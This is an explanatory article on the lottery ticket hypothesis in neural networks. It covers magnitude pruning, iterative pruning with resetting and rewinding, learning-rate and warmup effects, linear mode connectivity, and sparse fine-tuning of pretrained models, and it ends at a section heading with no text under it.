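# The lottery ticket hypothesis: finding sparse sub-networks that train to full accuracy, and reusing them to adapt a model

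## Pruning, masks and what the hypothesis claims

The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current image recognition and language software. It holds that a large network with random starting values already contains, before any training, a much smaller network that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed the idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019. Carbin explained the name to MIT News, in *Smarter training of neural networks*, by comparing the setup of a large random network to "buying a big bag of tickets", only a few of which will win.

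### Weights, training and accuracy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed operation to the sum, such as turning negative results into zero. The last layer's output is the prediction. The network is usually written f(x; θ), where θ is the list of all its weights. A dense network has every connection present.

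Training starts from random weights, a step called random initialisation, and θ₀ denotes these starting values. The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) describes. The training program runs a few examples with known answers through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the right answers. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in those directions. Each round is called an iteration, and even the small networks in this literature are trained for tens of thousands of iterations.

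Researchers judge the result by test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training, because a network can memorise the examples it trained on. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. It classified all the training images correctly and about 86% of the test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network still fitted every training image, but its test accuracy fell to just under 10%, about the same as guessing.

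That network had more than thirty weights for every training image. Researchers call a network over-parameterised when it has more weights than training examples, as in the CIFAR-10 example, or when it has far more weights than the task requires, which is the sense that matters more here. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) uses this second definition and supports it with an experiment in which up to 98% of the connections in two small networks could be removed with minimal loss of performance. Nobody can say in advance what size of network a task requires. The common strategy, according to Hoefler and colleagues, is therefore to train a network that is too big and compress it afterwards, and there is evidence that the oversized network is also easier to train with SGD.

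### Pruning, and a puzzle

Pruning removes weights from a network. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values after training, on the reasoning that a weight near zero contributes little to the sums it enters.

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, deleted every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and then trained the remaining connections further, starting from the values they already had. AlexNet, an image network, shrank from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate on the ImageNet photograph collection went from 42.78% to 42.77%. The larger VGG-16 went from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error fell slightly. Without the further training, AlexNet's accuracy began to drop once about a third of the connections were left,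 but with it and several rounds of pruning, accuracy held until about a tenth were left.

If 8% of the weights are enough, it seems wasteful to train the other 92%. As Frankle put it to MIT News, "why can't you just create one that's the right size at the beginning?" In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, Frankle calls this a naive question that came up while reading papers on pruning, and says it went against the accepted view that networks need their extra weights to learn.

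Early experiments supported the common view that pruned networks train worse from scratch. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) removed groups of weights from ResNet-56, an image network. After pruning and further training, its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.94%, against 6.96% for the dense network. The same pruned architecture trained from scratch had an error of 8.69%, although pruning had removed only 13.7% of the weights. The gap was smaller for a version of VGG-16 with 64% of its weights removed, which had an error of 6.60% after pruning and further training and 6.88% when trained from scratch. Han and colleagues also advised against giving the pruned layers new random values. But in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that pruned versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 usually did better when trained from scratch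 than when fine-tuned from their inherited weights.

There were two known ways to start training a pruned network. Keeping the values that training had produced worked, but drawing new random ones often did not. Frankle and Carbin tried a third, resetting the surviving weights to the values they had held before training began.

### Masks and sub-networks

A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight in θ, that marks which weights stay. Applying it means multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask, written m ⊙ θ. The remaining network, f(x; m ⊙ θ), is a sub-network.

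In this example, which uses invented numbers, a layer has three inputs and two units, and so six weights. Weights 1 to 3 feed the first unit and weights 4 to 6 feed the second.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, θ₀ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value after training | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.05 | 0.7 |
| Mask, m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
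| Start of the sub-network, m ⊙ θ₀ | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Magnitude pruning kept the two weights that were largest after training, 0.9 and 1.1, but the sub-network uses their initial values, shown in the top row. Weights 2 and 6 were the largest of the six before training, but they were pruned because the mask depends on sizes at the end of training.

Masking also changes what the layer computes. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 2, the first unit's initial sum is 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.3 in the full network and 0.3 in the sub-network, even though the surviving weight has the same value in both.

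The density of a mask is the share of weights it keeps, here two out of six, or 33%. Its sparsity is the share it removes, here 67%. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share that remains, so a sparsity of 25% in their work means that three quarters of the weights are gone. Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, found that "pruned %" meant the share removed in some papers and the share left in others.

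### The hypothesis, stated exactly

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a sub-network that, when trained on its own from its original starting values, matches the whole network's test accuracy after at most as many iterations. All the other weights stay at zero throughout this training.

The formal version compares two training runs on the same data. In the first, the dense network f(x; θ) starts from θ₀. Its loss on a set of validation examples, which are also kept out of training, reaches its lowest point at iteration j, and its test accuracy at that moment is a. In the second, the sub-network f(x; m ⊙ θ) starts from m ⊙ θ₀ and trains with m fixed. It reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which

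- j′ ≤ j, so that training takes no longer;
- a′ ≥ a, so that accuracy is no worse;
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|, where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| the number of weights in the dense network, so that far fewer weights are left.

A sub-network that meets all three conditions, together with its starting values, is a winning ticket. The third condition is needed because a mask of all ones would trivially satisfy the first two. This condition has no fixed threshold, but in Frankle and Carbin's experiments on small image networks, winning tickets had a density of 10–20% or less. They applied the accuracy condition strictly. In one set of runs on VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, they found sub-networks within one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy at densities down to 3.5%, but did not call them winning tickets because their accuracy was still lower.

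The hypothesis is that a suitable mask m exists, and it includes no method for finding m among the possible masks. The toy layer above has 64 of them, and Frankle and Carbin's smallest network, with 266,000 weights, has 2 to the power 266,000. They found their masks by training the dense network first and seeing which weights ended up large, so they did not save any training. As a control, they kept a winning ticket's mask but drew new random starting values. The sub-network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, so they concluded that the particular starting values matter as well as the pattern of connections.

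### Three claims under one name

The hypothesis in this exact form has held up in part. Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, write that sub-networks able to match the dense network are not known to exist in general at random initialisation, but are known to exist after a short period of dense training. Frankle's doctoral thesis (2023), *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, similarly places them at initialisation in small settings and at a point less than 5% of the way through training in large ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that the evidence strongly indicates that the hypothesis holds, which is best read as referring to the amended version that allows some dense training first. They add that the idea has not led to a practical way to train networks.

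Frankle and Carbin also "conjecture (but do not empirically show)" that SGD seeks out and trains a well-initialised subset of a network's weights. On this account, larger networks train more easily because they contain more candidate subsets. The conjecture does not follow from the hypothesis. Even if a sub-network can train well alone, its weights may behave differently when all the others are training alongside them, because each weight's steps depend on a loss to which every weight contributes. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan raised this point in a comment on johnswentworth's post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021). He argued that the original experiments do not show that SGD "finds" a ticket, and that the weights need not take the same values when the sub-network trains alone as when the full network trains.

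This distinction is easy to overlook. For example, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) presents the idea that training searches the full network and identifies the winning sub-network as part of the hypothesis.

A third claim, the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a large enough random network contains a sub-network that performs well with every weight still at its random starting value. Ramanujan and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found one inside an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller image network, on ImageNet. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved a version of the claim for sufficiently over-parameterised networks. Their proof allows the random network's size to be up to a polynomial in the size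 of the network it must approximate, whereas Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis is about the networks that people ordinarily train.

The sub-network's behaviour appears only once the other weights are removed. In the toy layer, for example, the first unit gave −0.3 in the full network and 0.3 in the sub-network. The strong version can therefore mislead people into imagining that the random network contains a working image recogniser that training only has to amplify. The *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* page on LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed, describes the original hypothesis in roughly those terms, and so conflates all three claims. In johnswentworth's view, choosing the mask does a good deal of the optimisation and changes what the units compute.

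### Retraining a few weights of a pretrained model

Since about 2021, researchers have also used the lottery ticket procedure to adapt pretrained models. A pretrained model has already had long training on general data. The usual next step is fine-tuning, which trains all of its weights a little further on a specific task.

Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned a language model in full, noted which weights had moved furthest, and returned everything to the pretrained values. Then they trained again, this time letting only those weights change. The outcome is a sparse update, a list of changes φ that is zero for most weights, and the adapted model is F(·; θ + φ). For one of their models, the multilingual language model mBERT, the updates that adapted it to a new language changed 4.3% of the weights. (They call this a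 "sparsity of 4.3%", which in the terms above is a density.)

This resembles the original procedure closely: train, choose a mask, go back, train again. The difference lies in what happens to the weights outside the mask. Suppose the trained values in the table are a pretrained model, and use the same mask to choose which weights may change. An update of (0.1, 0, 0, −0.3, 0, 0) gives

θ + φ = (1.0, −0.1, 0.2, 0.8, −0.05, 0.7).

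All six weights are still in use, whereas the sub-network with the same mask started from (0.3, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), and four of its connections never carried a signal.

A successful sparse update is therefore not evidence of a winning ticket. Testing for one in mBERT would mean setting the other 95.7% of the weights to zero and checking whether the remaining weights could still learn the task. Ansell and colleagues had no reason to run this test, because their result concerns how few weights need to change when the rest of a capable model stays in place. It would hold even if the selected weights were useless on their own.

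The same kind of mask can also perform differently in the two settings. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when a pretrained language model is trained further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, training a randomly chosen subset of its weights is enough, provided the subset is large enough. It also cites earlier work on image tasks in which random sparse sub-networks did worse than those found by repeated pruning. A likely reason is that the language model's unchanged weights already supply most of its ability, so it matters less which weights are trained. However, a sparse update shrinks only the record of the change, and whoever uses it still has to store and run the whole model.

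## Finding a winning ticket by repeated pruning

The search method that Frankle and Carbin introduced and Ansell and colleagues adapted is now called iterative magnitude pruning. It is simple to run but takes a lot of compute, and its success depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step.

### The procedure

1. Draw random starting values θ₀ for the dense network and save a copy. Set every entry of the mask m to one.
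2. Train the network for a fixed number of iterations.
3. Rank the surviving weights by absolute value and remove the smallest, typically 20% of them, by changing their mask entries to zero.
4. Return the remaining weights to their saved starting values. The result is the sub-network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on this smaller network until it reaches the density wanted, or until its accuracy drops below the dense network's.

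Each pass through steps 2 to 4 is a round and produces one candidate ticket. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) defines the winning ticket as the sparsest candidate whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the dense network's, which is a little looser than the original condition.

Repeating the loop matters because removing some weights changes what the others learn. In the six-weight layer of the previous section, a single pruning step kept weights 1 and 4. Suppose instead that the first round removes only the two smallest, weights 2 and 5. The other four are reset to their initial values of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 and trained again. The first unit now has only weights 1 and 3, so weight 3, which ended at 0.2 when weight 2 was present, might end at 0.8 and be kept.

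Han and colleagues had already used a repeated loop without step 4. Frankle and Carbin also tried keeping the trained weights between rounds and resetting them to θ₀ only once, at the end. On all four small networks they compared, resetting after every round gave higher accuracy and faster training when few weights remained. This may be because each new mask then comes from a network trained under the same conditions as the final ticket, starting from θ₀ with most connections already missing.

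### How many rounds, and what they cost

If every round keeps 80% of the weights, n rounds leave 0.8ⁿ of them. More generally, to reach density r in n rounds, each round must keep r^(1/n) of the surviving weights. Reaching 10% in five rounds, for example, means keeping 0.1^(1/5) ≈ 63% each time and removing 37%. (Frankle and Carbin's paper prints the rule as pruning p^(1/n)% per round, which does not work if p is the share to remove. The root has to apply to the share kept.)

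| Rounds at 20% | Density | Full trainings, including the ticket's own |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 4 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 8 |
| 11 | 8.6% | 12 |
| 15 | 3.5% | 16 |
| 19 | 1.4% | 20 |

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, measure the training in epochs, where one epoch is a pass through the whole training set. If one training run takes 160 epochs, 11 rounds of training take 1,760.

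Removing more weights per round takes less computation but produces worse tickets. On their smallest network, Frankle and Carbin found that removing 10% or 20% per round preserved accuracy down to much smaller sizes than removing 40% or more. They settled on 20%, which kept most of the benefit of 10%. Reaching a density of 3.5% takes about 32 rounds at 10%, 15 at 20% and 7 at 40%.

The percentage applies to the remaining weights, so each round removes fewer than the last. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) compared this schedule with one that removes the same number of weights every round, and found that the shrinking schedule did better in most cases. They kept the trained weights instead of resetting them to θ₀, so the comparison is more relevant to pruning in general than to winning tickets.

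### Lenet on handwritten digits

Frankle and Carbin's main test case was Lenet-300-100, a network with 266,000 weights. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and ten outputs. The task was to classify small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 55,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. Each training run lasted 50,000 iterations and used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. They repeated the whole experiment five times from different random starts and averaged the results.

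They measured training speed by the iteration at which validation loss was lowest, after which a network starts to overfit. Tickets trained faster as they got smaller, down to a density of 21.1%, where the lowest loss came 38% earlier than in the dense network. Further pruning slowed them down, and at 3.6%, or roughly 9,500 weights, they trained at the dense network's speed. Test accuracy followed a similar curve, peaking at a density of 13.5%, more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network, and returning to the dense network's level at 3.6%.

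(These densities are slightly higher than the powers of 0.8 in the table because the output layer, with only 1,000 weights, lost 10% per round instead of 20%.)

By iteration 50,000 nearly all the networks classified every training image correctly, yet the winning tickets were up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on the test images. Their accuracy gain therefore did not come from fitting the training data better.

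As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting values, three times per ticket. At 21% density, these reinitialised networks took 2.51 times as long as the original tickets to reach their lowest validation loss and were half a percentage point less accurate. Their accuracy fell below the dense network's at 21.1% density, while the original tickets' accuracy did not do so until 2.9%.

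They also varied the size of the starting network. Larger networks gave more accurate tickets at any given number of weights. But whatever the starting size, a ticket's accuracy fell back to that of its own dense network when between about 9,000 and 15,000 weights remained. For this task, then, the smallest workable ticket has a roughly fixed number of weights, and its size as a percentage depends as much on the size of the dense network as on the size of the ticket.

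The same pattern appeared with plain SGD and with SGD plus momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. With plain SGD at its best learning rates, the pruned networks still learned as fast as the dense network with less than 1% of the weights left, compared with about 3.6% for Adam. This part of the study included more than 3,000 training runs of Lenet and its variants.

### Pruning once instead

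One-shot pruning trains the network once, removes all the unwanted weights in a single step and resets the rest. It needs two training runs, whereas repeated pruning may need sixteen. On Lenet it found winning tickets, but larger ones. They learned faster than the dense network only down to a density of 17.6%, although they remained more accurate down to 5.17%. The smallest one-shot ticket that was both faster to learn and more accurate therefore had about 47,000 weights, five times as many as the smallest from repeated pruning.

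Other researchers have also found that repeated pruning helps mainly at high sparsity. On AlexNet, Han and colleagues could remove 80% of the weights in a single step without losing accuracy, and about 89% with repeated pruning. Janusz and colleagues found that pruning once, then training until accuracy stopped improving, worked better than repeated pruning when removing less than 80% of the weights, and that repeated pruning worked better beyond that. Neither group reset the weights.

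Ma and colleagues did reset the weights, and got more mixed results. On the small CIFAR image datasets, repeated pruning beat pruning in a single step in networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input directly to its output. In networks without them, such as VGG-16, there was no difference. On ImageNet and a reduced version of it, a single step did better than repeated pruning in every network with residual connections that they tried. The case for many rounds of pruning is therefore strongest for small datasets and very small tickets, the setting Frankle and Carbin studied.

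### What is special about the surviving weights

Frankle and Carbin ran several experiments on Lenet to find out why the original starting values help, mostly by ruling out simple answers.

Weights that ended up in the ticket moved further during the dense network's training than the others did. This counts against the possibility that the ticket's weights start close to their final values and need little training. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because magnitude pruning keeps weights that end up large, which favours those that grew.

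Another possible explanation is that winning tickets train well because their weights start out large. The surviving weights tended to have larger starting values than the pruned ones, at least in the later layers. If that were the whole explanation, one could remove the smallest weights before any training and skip the search. Frankle and Carbin tried this, and the resulting networks did even worse than reinitialised tickets. They also gave the weights in a ticket new starting values, drawn from the same distribution as the survivors' original ones. This kept the sizes typical of a ticket but did barely better than ordinary reinitialisation.

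A ticket's exact starting values do not matter much. Adding random noise with half the standard deviation of the original values hardly changed the tickets' accuracy. Noise with three times the original standard deviation lowered it, but the tickets still beat reinitialised networks. So a ticket depends on each weight starting at roughly its original value.

### Small convolutional networks

The next experiments used CIFAR-10 and three networks called Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, which have two, four and six convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so it uses the same few weights at every position. Each network ends with three fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for every input. Conv-2 has the most weights of the three because its fully connected layers receive a larger input.

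| Network | Weights | Fastest ticket (iterations to lowest validation loss) | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 1.6 times faster, at 21.1% density | 0.3 points, at 13.5% density |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times faster, at 8.8% | 3.4 points, at 4.6% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times faster, at 9.2% | 3.5 points, at 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times faster, at 15.1% | 3.3 points, at 26.4% |

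All three convolutional networks stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained. Their gains were much larger than Lenet's, but the dense networks also started with low accuracy for CIFAR-10. Before pruning, Conv-2 had a validation accuracy of 67.6%, and even Conv-6 reached only about 79%, while larger networks with standard training exceed 90%. The dense networks overfit badly, so removing weights could improve their accuracy a lot.

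The experiments with dropout support that reading. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training iteration, and is a common remedy for overfitting. It raised the dense Conv-6's validation accuracy to 81.3%, almost the same as the 81.5% achieved by pruning to 9.31% density without dropout. A Conv-6 ticket trained with dropout reached 84.8% at 10.5% density, so pruning added a benefit beyond that of dropout alone. The speed advantage shrank to about 1.5 times.

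The reinitialised controls gave less clear results in the convolutional networks. With moderate pruning, the accuracy of reinitialised Conv-2 and Conv-4 tickets held steady and even rose a little, which suggests that the pattern of connections has some value without the original starting values. Yet in all the convolutional networks, reinitialised tickets did no better than sub-networks with the same number of randomly chosen connections. The ticket's mask beat a random one only in Lenet. Frankle and Carbin guess that this is because MNIST digits sit in the centre of the image, so the useful connections lead from the central pixels. Han and colleagues had seen that pattern in a pruned Lenet, whose surviving first-layer weights clustered around the middle of the image.

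*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* repeated the procedure on a small scale in 2026. At 10% density, its sub-networks came within 1.15 points of the dense network but did not match it, so they were not winning tickets by the strict definition.

### Pruning by layer or across the whole network

Step 3 can rank the weights within each layer or across the whole network. Layer-wise pruning removes the same share of weights from each layer. Global pruning removes the smallest weights in the network, whichever layer they belong to, so a layer whose weights grow large in training loses fewer of them.

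Frankle and Carbin pruned Lenet and the Conv networks layer by layer. They pruned the output layer at half the normal rate, because it is so small that pruning it soon stops helping. In each round, they removed 20% of the weights in the fully connected layers, but only 10% in the convolutional layers of Conv-2 and Conv-4 and 15% in those of Conv-6. Convolutional layers hold less than 1% of the weights in Conv-2, so pruning them barely shrinks the network and risks a large drop in accuracy.

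The larger networks they studied next needed a different approach. VGG-19 has 20 million weights, but its first convolutional layer has only 1,728, in 64 filters of 27 weights each, while its last has 2.35 million. After 12 rounds of layer-wise pruning at 20%, 6.9% of the network's weights remain, and the first layer has about 119, fewer than two per filter. After 19 rounds the first layer would have about 25 weights, so at least 39 of its 64 filters would have no connection to the image. The last layer would still have about 34,000 weights.

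The results fit this arithmetic. With the best training settings, layer-wise pruning found winning tickets in VGG-19 down to a density of 6.9%, and global pruning found them down to 1.5%. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that small layers had become bottlenecks under layer-wise pruning. Global pruning helped less in the network they called Resnet-18, whose layers differ less in size.

Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, tested the bottleneck idea more directly in a different kind of network, a small convolutional one that detects attacks on connected devices by sorting internet traffic into 34 types. Its first layer has 192 weights in 64 filters. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer left the first layer with 38, and 46% of its filters lost all their inputs. Macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that counts every traffic type equally, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas left the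 first layer unpruned, or pruned globally to the same overall sparsity, macro-F1 fell by only 0.013.

However, recalculating the averages that the network uses to rescale its first layer's outputs recovered most of the lost score without changing any weight. Much of the damage therefore came from averages that no longer matched the thinned layer's outputs, not from a lack of capacity. The weights in this experiment kept their trained values after pruning, so it confirms the danger of thin layers but gives less evidence about whether such layers can learn again from θ₀.

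Global pruning also has limits. At very high sparsity it can remove a whole layer, according to earlier findings cited by Biswas. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, observed that there was no consensus on how to divide sparsity between layers, and proposed rescaling each weight's magnitude before ranking it globally. In their image classification tests, this beat the popular alternatives, including when the surviving weights were reset to earlier values.

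### The learning-rate problem

VGG-19 and Resnet-18 are closer to the networks people used in practice. At the standard initial learning rate of 0.1, repeated pruning found no winning tickets in either network. The sub-networks did no better than sub-networks with the same masks and new random starting values. (The network labelled Resnet-18 was actually ResNet-20, a much smaller network with about 271,000 weights, as Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) point out in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.)

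At a learning rate of 0.01, the familiar pattern returned, and the original starting values again made a clear difference. But networks trained at this rate end up less accurate. The best Resnet-18 tickets reached 89.5%, compared with 90.5% for the dense network at the high rate. Matching a dense network also trained at the low rate is a weaker result than the hypothesis predicts. Frankle and Carbin tried rates in between but found none above 0.01 that worked for either network.

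Their partial remedy was warmup, which raises the learning rate linearly from zero to its full value over the first part of training. In VGG-19, a warmup of 10,000 iterations out of about 112,000 solved the problem. It also made the dense network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 about one percentage point more accurate, and winning tickets exceeded that improved accuracy down to a density of 1.5%, about 300,000 of the 20 million weights.

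Warmup helped less in Resnet-18. With warmup, a learning rate of 0.03 produced winning tickets with as few as 11.8% of the weights. A ticket with 27.1% of the weights matched the 90.5% accuracy that the dense network reached at the standard learning rate. No warmup tested produced winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1. The successful warmup was also extreme, lasting 20,000 of the 30,000 iterations, so the learning rate peaked just as the schedule cut it by a factor of ten.

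Frankle and Carbin used only 30,000 iterations, fewer than half the usual number for this network, because each experiment required 15 to 30 training runs. Frankle and colleagues later reran the comparison with 63,000 iterations and with VGG-16 in place of VGG-19. They chose the sparsest setting at which resetting the weights to their values from some point in training, not necessarily the start, still gave full accuracy.

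| Network and learning rate | Dense network's accuracy | Ticket's density | Ticket's accuracy compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 0.1 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 3.2 points lower |
| ResNet-20, 0.01 | 88.8% | 8.6% | 0.2 points higher |
| ResNet-20, 0.03 with warmup | 89.7% | 8.6% | 0.1 points lower |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 93.7% | 1.5% | 2.8 points lower |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 91.7% | 5.5% | 0.1 points lower |
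| VGG-16, 0.1 with warmup | 93.4% | 1.5% | 0.2 points lower |

With the longer training, even the dense ResNet-20 scores two points lower under the warmup recipe than under the standard one. Warmup therefore worked for VGG but not really for ResNet-20.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation*, argue that the learning rate matters so much because it determines how much of the starting point survives training. With small steps, a weight that starts large tends to end large. They measured this by counting how many of the largest weights before training were also among the largest after it. In ResNet-20, the overlap was notably higher at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1. On this account, the original starting values give a ticket an advantage only when the learning rate is too low to move the weights far from them, so winning tickets are a sign that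 the dense network was poorly trained.

Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a stricter definition of a winning ticket. They required a ticket to come within half a percentage point of the best accuracy that the dense network could reach at any learning rate on CIFAR-10, and to beat reinitialised versions of itself by more than half a point. No network they tested clearly passed, although MobileNet-v1, a compact network for phones, was borderline at a density of 16.8%. The number of training epochs also mattered. At a learning rate of 0.005, ResNet-20 reached 88.0% after 78 epochs and its ticket 87.1%, but after 160 epochs the dense network reached 89.6% and the ticket only 87.4%.

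These criticisms are right about ResNet-20, but the VGG results with warmup are hard to reconcile with the claim that tickets exist only in badly trained networks. The dense VGG-16 reached 93.4%, close to its best accuracy, and a ticket with 1.5% of the weights reached 93.2%. The same mask with new starting values reached only 90.7%. At least one well-trained network therefore has sub-networks whose original starting values matter. The difference from ResNet-20 may be due to spare capacity, since VGG-16 is more than fifty times larger.

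Evidence also suggests that the obstacle lies in the training method, not the networks. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) could reset large networks all the way to their starting values by using a training method whose outcome depends less on the random order of the training examples.

### What the first experiments left out

Frankle and Carbin tested only image classification, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not try ImageNet because training on its 1.2 million images takes far more compute, and the procedure needs fifteen or more trainings in a row, with the whole sequence repeated several times. They also removed only individual weights, which leaves the remaining connections scattered irregularly. They acknowledge that ordinary software and hardware are not built to exploit this pattern, so a ticket with a tenth of the weights does not run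 ten times faster.

On ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues pruned in one shot to save computing time. When they reset the surviving weights to their starting values, sub-networks of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two standard image networks, were each 2.4 points less accurate than the dense networks and less than a point more accurate than randomly chosen sub-networks. When they instead reset these weights to their values from shortly after training began, the sub-networks reached full accuracy.

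## Choosing which earlier weights to return to

Resetting the surviving weights to their starting values θ₀ works for Lenet but fails for the standard versions of ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For these larger networks, researchers now train the dense network briefly, save its weights, and return the surviving weights to the saved values after each round of pruning. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced this change in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They called it rewinding and used "resetting" only for a return to step 0.

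Let θₖ be the weights saved after k training steps. After each return to θₖ, training resumes with the learning rate that the original schedule set for step k. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

### Why the first steps matter

Warmup had worked in VGG-19, which suggested that a high learning rate does its damage early in training. Frankle and colleagues hypothesised that sparse networks are especially sensitive to SGD noise in this phase. SGD noise is the randomness that makes two training runs differ even when they start from identical weights. It arises because the training program shuffles the examples into a new order every epoch and often alters the images slightly at random.

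To test this, they trained copies of the same sub-network with different data orders and measured how far apart the final weights were. For ResNet-20 at about 17% density and the standard learning rate, the copies ended 66.4 units apart, about as far as copies of a randomly chosen sub-network (66.7). At the low learning rate, where repeated pruning does find winning tickets, the copies ended 7.1 units apart, compared with 28.9 for copies of a random sub-network.

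Rewinding had a similar effect without any change to the learning rate. As k increased from zero, the distance between copies fell quickly and accuracy rose. Sub-networks rewound to step 500 in ResNet-20, or step 100 in VGG-19, were more accurate than the dense network. Rewinding to a much later step often lowered accuracy again, probably because too few training steps remained for the sub-network to recover from pruning.

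### The instability test

Distances between weights are hard to interpret, because no particular distance marks the point at which two networks count as different solutions. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues therefore used a test based on error rates:

1. Train the dense network to step k.
2. Make two copies. To test a sub-network, apply its mask to both.
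3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and random image changes.
4. Measure the error of networks that lie on the straight line between the two results.

Each weight in a network on this line is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two copies. If a connection has the value 0.4 in copy A and 0.8 in copy B, its value halfway along is 0.6. Averaging two good networks can produce a useless one, because weights that work together in A may not work with those in B.

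The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends. If E(W) is the error of a network with weights W,

barrier(A, B) = max over α from 0 to 1 of E(αA + (1 − α)B) − [E(A) + E(B)] / 2.

The following error rates are invented.

| Share of copy A, α | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies made at step 0 | 8% | 35% | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| Copies made at step 2,000 | 8% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 9% |

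In the first row the ends average 9% and the worst point is 70%, so the barrier is 61 percentage points. In the second row the ends average 8.5% and the worst point is 9.1%, so the barrier is 0.6 points.

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. A network is stable to SGD noise if its copies end up connected in this way. Frankle and colleagues set the limit for the barrier at 2 points to allow for measurement noise. They checked 30 positions along each line and averaged the results over three random starts with three runs each. Linear mode connectivity also matters outside pruning, because averaging the weights of two connected models into a single model doesn't reduce accuracy (*Model Merging*, 2026).

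### When dense networks become stable

Only LeNet was stable from step 0, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line between the copies. In every other network, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, which is 90% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They all became stable later in training, ResNet-20 after 2,000 of its 63,000 steps and ResNet-50 on ImageNet after 18 of its 90 epochs.

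Copies made later have fewer steps in which to drift apart, which might have skewed this comparison. Frankle and colleagues reran the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every copy a full-length training run whatever the value of k. The outcome was indistinguishable from the original results.

A network that has just become stable is still far from fully trained. At step 2,000, ResNet-20 had a test error of about 25%, compared with 8.3% at the end, and its weights were still closer to their initial values than to their final ones. Stable copies also end up with different weights. The two copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 finished more than half as far apart as the network moves over all of training, but they lie in the same region of low error, which includes the line between them.

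### When sub-networks match the dense network

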